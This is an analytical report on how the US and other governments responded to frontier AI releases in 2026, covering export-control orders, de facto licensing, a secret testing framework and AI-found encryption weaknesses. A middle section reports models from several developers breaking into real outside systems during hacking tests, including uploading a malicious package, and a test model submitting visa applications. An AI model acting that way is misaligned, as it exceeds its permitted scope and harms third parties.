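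In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence and that publicly available models could do everything the report described. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

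Anthropic later tested the report's findings on several weaker models and said those models could reproduce them, a result in which it had an obvious interest. The government's account is also open to question. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, told a House committee that the decision rested on the department's evaluation of the risks. Asked who did that analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that officials had treated as inadequate on 12 June, though they may have formed that opinion only afterwards.

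### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls usually apply to published categories of goods and technology, so any company can look up whether it needs a licence. BIS can instead use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a named item. The requirement applies immediately.

From October 2022, the United States tightened export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). BIS often did this through is-informed letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, such letters often come before broader public restrictions, but none had been this sweeping. The chip letters concerned sales to particular customers, while the letter to Anthropic, as quoted by News Times (2026), covered "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person,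 wherever located.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. It applies only to items already subject to the regulations. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Presumably Lutnick cited it to bring the models under the regulations. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

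The letter needed no public notice because it was addressed to one company rather than issued as a general rule. The 2018 Act also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on public comment and judicial review. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve the letter that makes a licence necessary.

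That answer covers is-informed letters in general, but the emerging-technology provision may have its own requirements. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and if not, on what basis. If they are right, Commerce saved time partly by skipping a step the statute requires.

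The letter did not order Anthropic to shut the models down, and American citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use them in the United States. But the deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore had to know every user's nationality, and it had no reliable way to check this in real time, since an internet address can show a user's location but not their citizenship. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations and allowed no time to build a verification system, so cutting off everyone was the only safe way to comply.

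The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these could include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. As written, the letter would also have covered AISI, even though AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Commerce could loosen the restriction as easily as it had imposed it. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the one with more. That order makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who used the technology, since it could list the users of Mythos but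 not the general public.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to 9to5Mac, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early government access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic also promised to provide computing power for the government testers' research and staff to work alongside them. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic was now promising it as part of an agreement to end a ban.

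### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal dispute is mainly about what a user receives. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Sending the weights abroad would fit the ordinary meaning of an export, and Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest target for these laws. But a control limited to the weights would affect only the few people who handle them, such as Anthropic's foreign employees, and would not stop a customer in Toronto from using the model.

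To reach that customer, Commerce has to treat remote access as an export, and to reach a foreigner in the United States, it has to treat access as a "release" of technology. Its own past positions make both difficult. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have long taken to mean that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that House members did not think BIS already had that power.

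Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on how the deemed-export rule treats ordinary software. The rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run. BIS does not count handing over object code as a release, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce would likely respond by pointing to distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies do this. But distillation is also slow and imperfect, so Commerce would have to explain why it makes access to a chatbot a release when reverse engineering does not make handing over object code one.

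Commerce would have a better argument if it relied on the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks, so a detailed answer on building one could arguably count as controlled technology, and the user clearly receives it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers might help to build. It also covered access to Fable for recipes and essays, which would not be controlled technology on this theory.

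The military-intelligence provision has a similar problem of scope, because it concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter applied to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

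Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published software. The regulations generally do not apply to software that is already widely disseminated, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument "plausible". Commerce would struggle to object that the public could use Fable but not obtain a copy, because its own case depends on treating access to a model as a release. By that reasoning, Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, which looks a lot like publication. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, which only a few partners had.

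The free-speech argument is less developed. US sanctions law forbids the government to restrict "informational materials", and Legion, the customer that sued, argues that this protects Fable and its answers. But Lutnick relied on export law, which has no equivalent clause. A direct First Amendment claim would avoid that problem, but the court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech and whose speech they are. Judges usually avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on the statute, as they could here.

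### The best case for the government

The most persuasive defence of the letter combines the argument about dangerous answers with a practical point about safeguards. If officials had good reason to think that users could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain help with serious attacks, they could not have limited the order to dangerous answers, because doing so would have relied on those same safeguards to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Blocking all foreign access would have been crude, but possibly the only precaution available that evening. Rozenshtein thinks the government would need an argument of this kind, and he calls its legal framework "facially plausible".

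The 2018 Act also refers to emerging technologies in broad terms, and judges tend to be cautious about overruling the executive on national security. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Congress appears to have accepted the deemed-export rule by leaving it in place for years. The harm from a wrong decision was also limited because the decision was easy to reverse. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of two models, while a model that really helped foreign intelligence services attack American networks could have done damage that a later letter would not undo.

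This defence depends on how serious the reported weakness was, and the government has published little evidence of that. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. If weaker models on the market could produce the same results, as Anthropic says, shutting off Fable protected nobody. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which fits its stated reason less well than it fits the suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it was already fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to that suspicion by publicly celebrating the ban.

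If a court ever rules on how the order applies to ordinary foreign users, the government seems likely to lose. It would have a fair chance of defending a narrower order that covered only the model's weights or specific kinds of answers.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the directive, saying the order had caused the company "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the directive went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

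No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion's best answer would be that Commerce could impose such controls again. Kessler gave that argument some support in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

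Legion has another difficulty, which is that the letter was addressed to Anthropic and did not forbid Legion's American staff to use Fable. They lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Anthropic would have been a stronger plaintiff, but it chose to negotiate and had its models back in under three weeks. (Its court case against the Pentagon, still ongoing in November, concerns the "supply chain risk" label and will not settle what counts as an export.)

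A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release has good reasons to settle. If every developer settles, the courts may never decide whether Commerce had the power it used, and the department can keep using it.

### GPT-5.6 and the thirteen-day preview

While the ban was in force, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

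OpenAI complied the next day. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had started with a limited preview at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had been planning an open launch.

The government's exact role in choosing customers is disputed. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports, citing The Information, that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. That would give officials a veto, which being told the names might not.

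CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch, citing a source familiar with the situation. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

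The government made its request at least 14 days before GPT-5.6's public release, so its response time, measured from that release, was negative. Under Liu's strict test, the request does not count as a response because it created no enforceable obligation. The letter to Anthropic, sent three days after Fable's release, clearly does count, and was the US government's first binding act against a frontier model in this period. But the request delayed GPT-5.6's public release by 13 days, compared with the 19 days that the letter kept Fable off the market, so a test based only on legal force leaves out much of what the government achieved that summer.

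### Whether this was licensing

Under de facto licensing, developers wait for government consent to release a model although no law requires it. Soon after the letter, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that companies now needed permission to release a frontier model. That went further than the facts at the time, because the ban came after Anthropic had released Fable, reportedly with the government's approval. If the report of approval is right, the episode was in one respect worse for the company than licensing, since a licence normally gives its holder some protection against the government changing its mind three days later.

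GPT-5.6 fits the definition much better. OpenAI was ready for a general launch, but the government asked it to hold back, and it waited until officials had finished more tests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the ban on Anthropic's models served as an implicit threat. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, is strongly critical of Trump, although it concedes that another administration might have taken similar action over Mythos. Its argument fits the timing, because the licence requirement for Fable was still in force when OpenAI agreed to the preview.

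A White House official rejected the description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said that testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary, and pointed out that the June order ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary, and unlike Anthropic, it never received a binding order.

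As the official said, no law required OpenAI to get permission. But the claim of de facto licensing is about how companies behave when they could lawfully refuse, so the denial does not really answer it. OpenAI said it accepted the preview because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". A company that felt free to launch whenever it liked could have released the model broadly without a preview. Kessler's testimony a week after the launch makes it even harder to believe that OpenAI's choice was voluntary, because he connected the executive order's voluntary process to the powers BIS could use against companies that stayed out of it.

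Two companies in one month are not enough to establish a permanent system, and OpenAI may have cooperated partly to stay on good terms with a government that is also a customer. But "de facto licensing" describes those 13 days better than the White House's account does.

An applicant for an ordinary licence usually knows the criteria and has someone to appeal to. In June, the four House members asked Lutnick to explain by the 26th what criteria he would use to restore access to Anthropic's models, how long it would take and who in the administration would decide. The framework that agencies completed in August may cover the same points for future models, but the administration declined to publish it.

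## August to December 2026: secret rules, incident reports and warnings before release

The agencies finished the voluntary framework for testing frontier models by 1 August 2026, the deadline in President Trump's June order. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would meet at the White House the next day to discuss it. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

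### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents. The framework keeps the 30-day preview from the order. The government has classified its benchmarks and the thresholds that decide which models the framework covers. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House kept it private and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

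Keeping the tests secret makes sense. If officials published their hacking exercises, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA. The White House's reason for withholding the rest is less clear, since publishing a rule about when the 30 days begin, or about who hears a developer's objection, would not help anyone attack a network.

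In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies and makes everyone else work without knowing the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the framework to a selected group of technology companies in August and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

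If the threshold stays fixed, open-weight models could soon reach it, even if few small companies train models anywhere near the frontier. In July, AISI put the best open-weight model only four to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking tasks. Developers of open-weight models also need advance notice more than Anthropic did in June, because they cannot switch a model off once people have downloaded it.

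The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in late August, after the framework was complete, so a blanket ban on sharing seems unlikely. But a week later Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and outsiders cannot check whether the framework contributed to this. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026), and the framework appears to have remained unpublished in early December.

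The NSA may also have been doing more than the public documents suggest. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. He named no models or sources, so he may partly have meant the events of June. If there were further cases, the de facto licensing that delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days continued after that model.

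### Security tests that reached real companies

That same summer, several developers disclosed that tests of their models had gone wrong. In a hacking test, the evaluator tells a model to break into a network that exists only for the test. This is safe as long as the model cannot reach any other network.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which programmers install other people's code.

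Anthropic blamed both the faulty setup and the models' behaviour, which it judged misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Because Anthropic was assessing its own products, its admission of recklessness is more convincing than its finding of no concealment. The assessment leaves out a separate incident that British government testers reported.

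Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). These cases brought the number of affected developers to four, so one team's carelessness cannot explain the problem.

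These incidents complicate the case for pre-release testing, because testers can end up telling a powerful model to attack something before anyone knows how the model will behave. A government that asks for more tests therefore also needs to know how well testers, including its own, isolate their networks.

For Anthropic, the delay can be measured from 30 July, the date of its first disclosure. News of the European Commission's demand for information from Anthropic and OpenAI came on 9 October, 71 days after that disclosure and 30 days after Anthropic's last. The delay since the break-ins themselves was longer, because staff first had to notice what a model had done and investigate it. It is unclear how long that took in each case.

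It is also unclear whether any authority has punished a company over the incidents. The Commission had not done so by 4 December, when it was still assessing the companies' replies. AISI has no power to punish anyone. Ordinary hacking laws forbid breaking into a company's servers, but prosecutors generally have to show intent, and the testers believed the targets were simulated. California's reporting deadline applies only to much worse events. A company whose systems a model entered might have a claim for damages, but it would have to show its losses from the intrusion.

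### The White House Accord

The US government next sought a agreement with developers. On 29 September, AI chief executives signed the White House Accord, a pledge on "super intelligence", the administration's term for very advanced AI. Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. As a moral obligation, the pledge carries no fine and gives no agency the power to enforce it.

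The Next Web reported that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023. Both are less prominent than OpenAI or Anthropic in building frontier models, but other developers depend on their data centres.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later said in a statement that the companies that signed had committed to "act responsibly and in the best interest of the American people and the world" (quoted in Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). A court could do little to enforce such a promise, because two people can disagree in good faith about whether a company has kept it.

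The accord may still have some force. After the June letter to Anthropic, a developer that breaks a moral promise to the same government has reason to worry about its next release. But this enforcement is uncertain, because it depends on how officials feel about the company as well as on what the company did.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton chairs it, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor.

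The four wrote to AI companies in the week of the first official meeting, warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The warning set no specific deadline. A developer that takes two weeks to investigate a break-in before reporting it would miss the five-day deadline in the EU code of practice and meet California's 15-day deadline, but it cannot know whether Clayton would tolerate the delay. Michael's job is to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover a much broader range of events than those that trigger the state laws, and it would cover all the known break-ins of the summer. But the system was still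 a plan in October, and the people at the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. OpenAI has recently released a model about every 81 days, so officials should expect at least one new frontier model while they deliberate.

The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biological risks and dual-use technology; and "model control and accountability". The 120-day deadline applies to the Force's own work, and the advisers do not seem to have a separate public deadline. They would have to deliver the report before 12 February for it to influence the Force's decisions. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross,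 will run a working group on the accord.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

The break-ins became public after the harm was done. In December the government warned about a capability in models that the public could not yet use.

Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to solve without a secret key. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, use two different problems of this kind, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both. No such machine exists yet, but governments are preparing by moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses other problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. NIST released its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

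On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

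A weakness in the mathematics underlying cryptography is harder to repair than the software flaws that Mythos Preview found in the spring. A company can fix a programming mistake with an update, but if the mathematical problem is easier to solve than people thought, every organisation that relies on it has to switch to another algorithm or at least use longer keys. Some equipment has its cryptography fixed for its working life, so the owner may have to replace the hardware.

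The US government had already begun such a change. Trump signed an executive order on 22 June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography in federal systems, and two days later *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) told agencies how to carry it out. The order gave agencies until 2035 to finish. By 2030 the most important systems had to change how they agree on secret keys, and by 2031 they had to change how they sign data. The NSA therefore had a remedy ready in December and only had to tell people to apply it sooner.

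### Who knew, and when

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency did not identify the companies or the algorithms.

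Some people outside the US government already knew more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that "we were briefed on something". The Financial Times reported the two developers' role the next day (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

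| Who | What they knew | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| NSA and CAISI | That AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics | Since summer, according to VandeHei |
| US government | The weaknesses | "Promptly" after the companies found them; date unknown |
| NCSC | The discovery | By 3 December; exact date unknown |
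| Cloudflare | Some details | By 2 December; exact date unknown |
| The public | That AI companies had reported discoveries | 2 December |
| The public | That the companies were Anthropic and OpenAI | 3 December from the press; confirmed on 5 December |
| The public | Which algorithms are affected | Still unknown on 6 December |

The NSA's warning came three days before the companies' public disclosure on 5 December, so the agency's response time is negative whether measured from that disclosure or from the models' release. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for release until the models come out. The warning did come after the private disclosure, probably by well over three days.

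Two accounts give clues to its length. VandeHei writes that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had been talking to the government since summer. That would put the first conversations at least two months before the warning, though the companies may have described only general progress at that stage. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic had held back its cryptography research since October at the NSA's request. If this is right, officials were worried by 31 October at the latest, 32 days before their first public warning. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the NSA has disputed that it asked for a pause.

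A wait of a month or more may have been reasonable, because officials had to check that the weaknesses were real, decide what they could safely publish and brief allies. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Still, a response time of minus three days makes the government look quicker than it was.

### A week of mixed messages

The NSA's warning came at a bad moment, after rumours spread in late November that AI was close to settling P versus NP. This is the question of whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve, and some possible answers would undermine much of modern cryptography.

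On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. It wrote that the result had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematical objects those standards use. Independent cryptographers in the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the method would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

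On Monday a leading AI company expressed less confidence in some of the new standards, and on Wednesday the NSA told people to adopt them quickly. The two announcements were compatible, because the secret discoveries concerned older algorithms and the attack on the newer ones was impractical. But readers could not yet tell whether the NSA was referring to Monday's paper or to something else. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, described the connection as unclear that day.

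The American agencies also published two statements that seemed to conflict. On its own website, the NSA called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a second statement, with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it wrote that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

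Both statements can be true. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A military plan that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at risk now if someone can break the encryption ten years from now, but a card payment made this morning will be of little use to a thief by then. The NSA was mainly addressing people who protect data that must stay secret for a long time, but the public read both statements and had to work out the difference.

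The technical guidance told operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for its own use, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It did not state that anyone had broken or weakened them. As a stopgap for systems that could not change yet, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Prince advised organisations to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" could be at risk. An engineer reading both would not know whether longer RSA keys were a reasonable precaution or a waste of money.

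Eight technology companies, including the two developers as well as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the official advice that evening. Their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) urged organisations to make the transition as soon as possible but did not explain the discoveries. Some journalists guessed at the details. Tangermann's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), went well beyond what the agency had announced.

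Britain gave the clearest public explanation that week. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The prime minister's office also endorsed the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

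### The coordinated statements of 5 December

By the end of the week, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies had fallen sharply and cybersecurity shares had soared. Investors had reason to worry about cryptocurrencies because the NSA's guidance covered some of the methods that protect them, but they had no good way to judge the size of the risk.

On Saturday 5 December, the administration, Anthropic and OpenAI issued coordinated statements to calm the public. Caputo and colleagues describe these as an effort to avoid repeating the chaotic warnings of the previous days. The two companies confirmed that they had made the discoveries, that these were unrelated to the lattice papers and that they had consulted the government about "what to disclose and when". The White House circulated the companies' text alongside Clayton's statement. A US official told Axios, "Bank accounts are not being drained."

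This answered the questions that had caused most of the confusion without giving attackers much help. The government could probably have answered some of them on Wednesday. For example, it was safe enough to disclose that the discoveries had nothing to do with Monday's paper, since a British official told journalists so on Thursday. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the process "messy and confusing" and notes that neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the weaknesses break an algorithm or merely weaken the assumptions behind it. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a report that the most widely feared outcome, a break of RSA-2048, had not happened.

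The companies had a fair reason for withholding the names of the algorithms, because naming one would tell other researchers, including those working for hostile governments, where to look. Naming a weak algorithm would also help defenders less than naming a software flaw, because the remedy for the older public-key methods is largely the same whichever one is weak. A bank can replace both RSA and elliptic curves with the new standards without knowing which prompted the warning, though knowing would help it decide which to replace first, since a large organisation may take years to find and change every system.

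### How much time defenders gained

Defenders now have until someone else finds the same weaknesses and works out how to use them, and nobody can estimate from public information how long that will take. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The warning came too late for data that an adversary has already copied, because changing the encryption now does not protect the old copy.

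Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that know most about the problem, responded to the warning by bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography. They had planned it for several years away and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. This is better evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses than their public reassurances, because it will take money and engineers' time.

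Official timetables changed less. The NCSC kept its plan, under which the highest-priority British systems must change by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any suggestion that those dates were optional. He added that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get the improvement without doing anything. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), NCSC guidance published around the same time, advised organisations to prepare for faster change in cryptography. Cryptographic agility is the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly, which would also help if the new standards turned out to have weaknesses.

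Like the April warnings to banks, the December guidance was aimed at people who might be attacked. It placed no duty on model developers. The early warning was possible because both companies tested for dangerous mathematical abilities before release and told the government when they found some. A developer that did not test for them could have released a model with the same abilities without knowing it.

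### The dispute over pausing research

According to VandeHei, the administration had also privately asked the companies to pause this kind of research. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. He could not establish whether every company had agreed. According to Faisal's summary of the Reuters report, however, all three stopped work at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November.

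On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei's account could still be true, because he attributes the request to the Trump administration as a whole, and it could have come from another office. The companies' joint statement mentioned tighter security and restricted access to the findings, but not a pause. If the request was real, it was the government's earliest known attempt to influence the work itself.

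The NSA may formally limit AI-powered cryptography work, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Faisal's *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The proposals would require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking research, restrict how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The agency has already shared the proposals with AI companies.

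Anthropic and OpenAI had argued against slowing such research the day before these proposals became public. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in being free to work, but their experience supports the argument, since two teams found weaknesses separately within a few months and a third could plausibly do the same. But a foreign team that steals the results does not have to repeat the work, which is a good reason to control who sees the findings even if the research continues.

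The proposed first look is harder to assess, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It may therefore want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the banks and hospitals that depend on the affected algorithm would like.

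## Why some responses became faster and others did not

The table below gives response times in days for the main episodes from ChatGPT to the encryption warnings. General rules count from the day they took effect. A cell is empty where no such act has a known date.

| Episode | Capability event | First official statement | First technical evaluation | First binding act | First general rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
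| ChatGPT | Released 30 November 2022 | | | 120 (Italy) | 258 (China) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Released 20 January 2025 | 4 (US Navy, to its staff) | 253 (CAISI) | 10 (Italy) | |
| Grok's images of real people | Public from late December 2025 | Under 14 (Ofcom) | | About 14 (EU, Indonesia) | About 340 (EU) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026 | 0 (US Treasury, Federal Reserve) | 6 (AISI) | | |
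| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Released 9 June 2026 | | Before release (AISI, US government) | 3 (US Commerce Department) | |
| GPT-5.6 | Released to the public 9 July 2026 | −14 or earlier (White House request) | Before release (CAISI) | | |
| Break-ins during tests | Disclosed by OpenAI by 21 July 2026 | 80 at most (European Commission) | | | |
| Weaknesses in encryption | Announced 5 December 2026 | −3 (NSA) | | | |

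Official statements have mostly come sooner than they did after ChatGPT, and two came before the event. But the column includes quite different acts, such as an instruction to sailors and a request to OpenAI.

If Italy's first order is counted from the data leak, the four binding acts took 10, 10, about 14 and 3 days. The apparent fall from 120 days to 3 comes from counting that order from an earlier date. Only the letter to Anthropic was faster than Italy was in March 2023, and one case is weak evidence of a trend.

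Governments have not become faster at introducing general rules. In the two recorded cases, China took 258 days in 2023 and the EU took about 340 days in 2026. Both had work to build on, as China had existing laws and the EU was already debating a bill.

The wrong starting event can also make a response look faster than it was. The headline of Shao (2026), *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, placed the NSA's warning just after Anthropic's paper on lattices. Counting from that paper gives a response time of two days, but the companies later explained that the discoveries behind the warning were unrelated to the paper.

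### One testing body and four Chinese models

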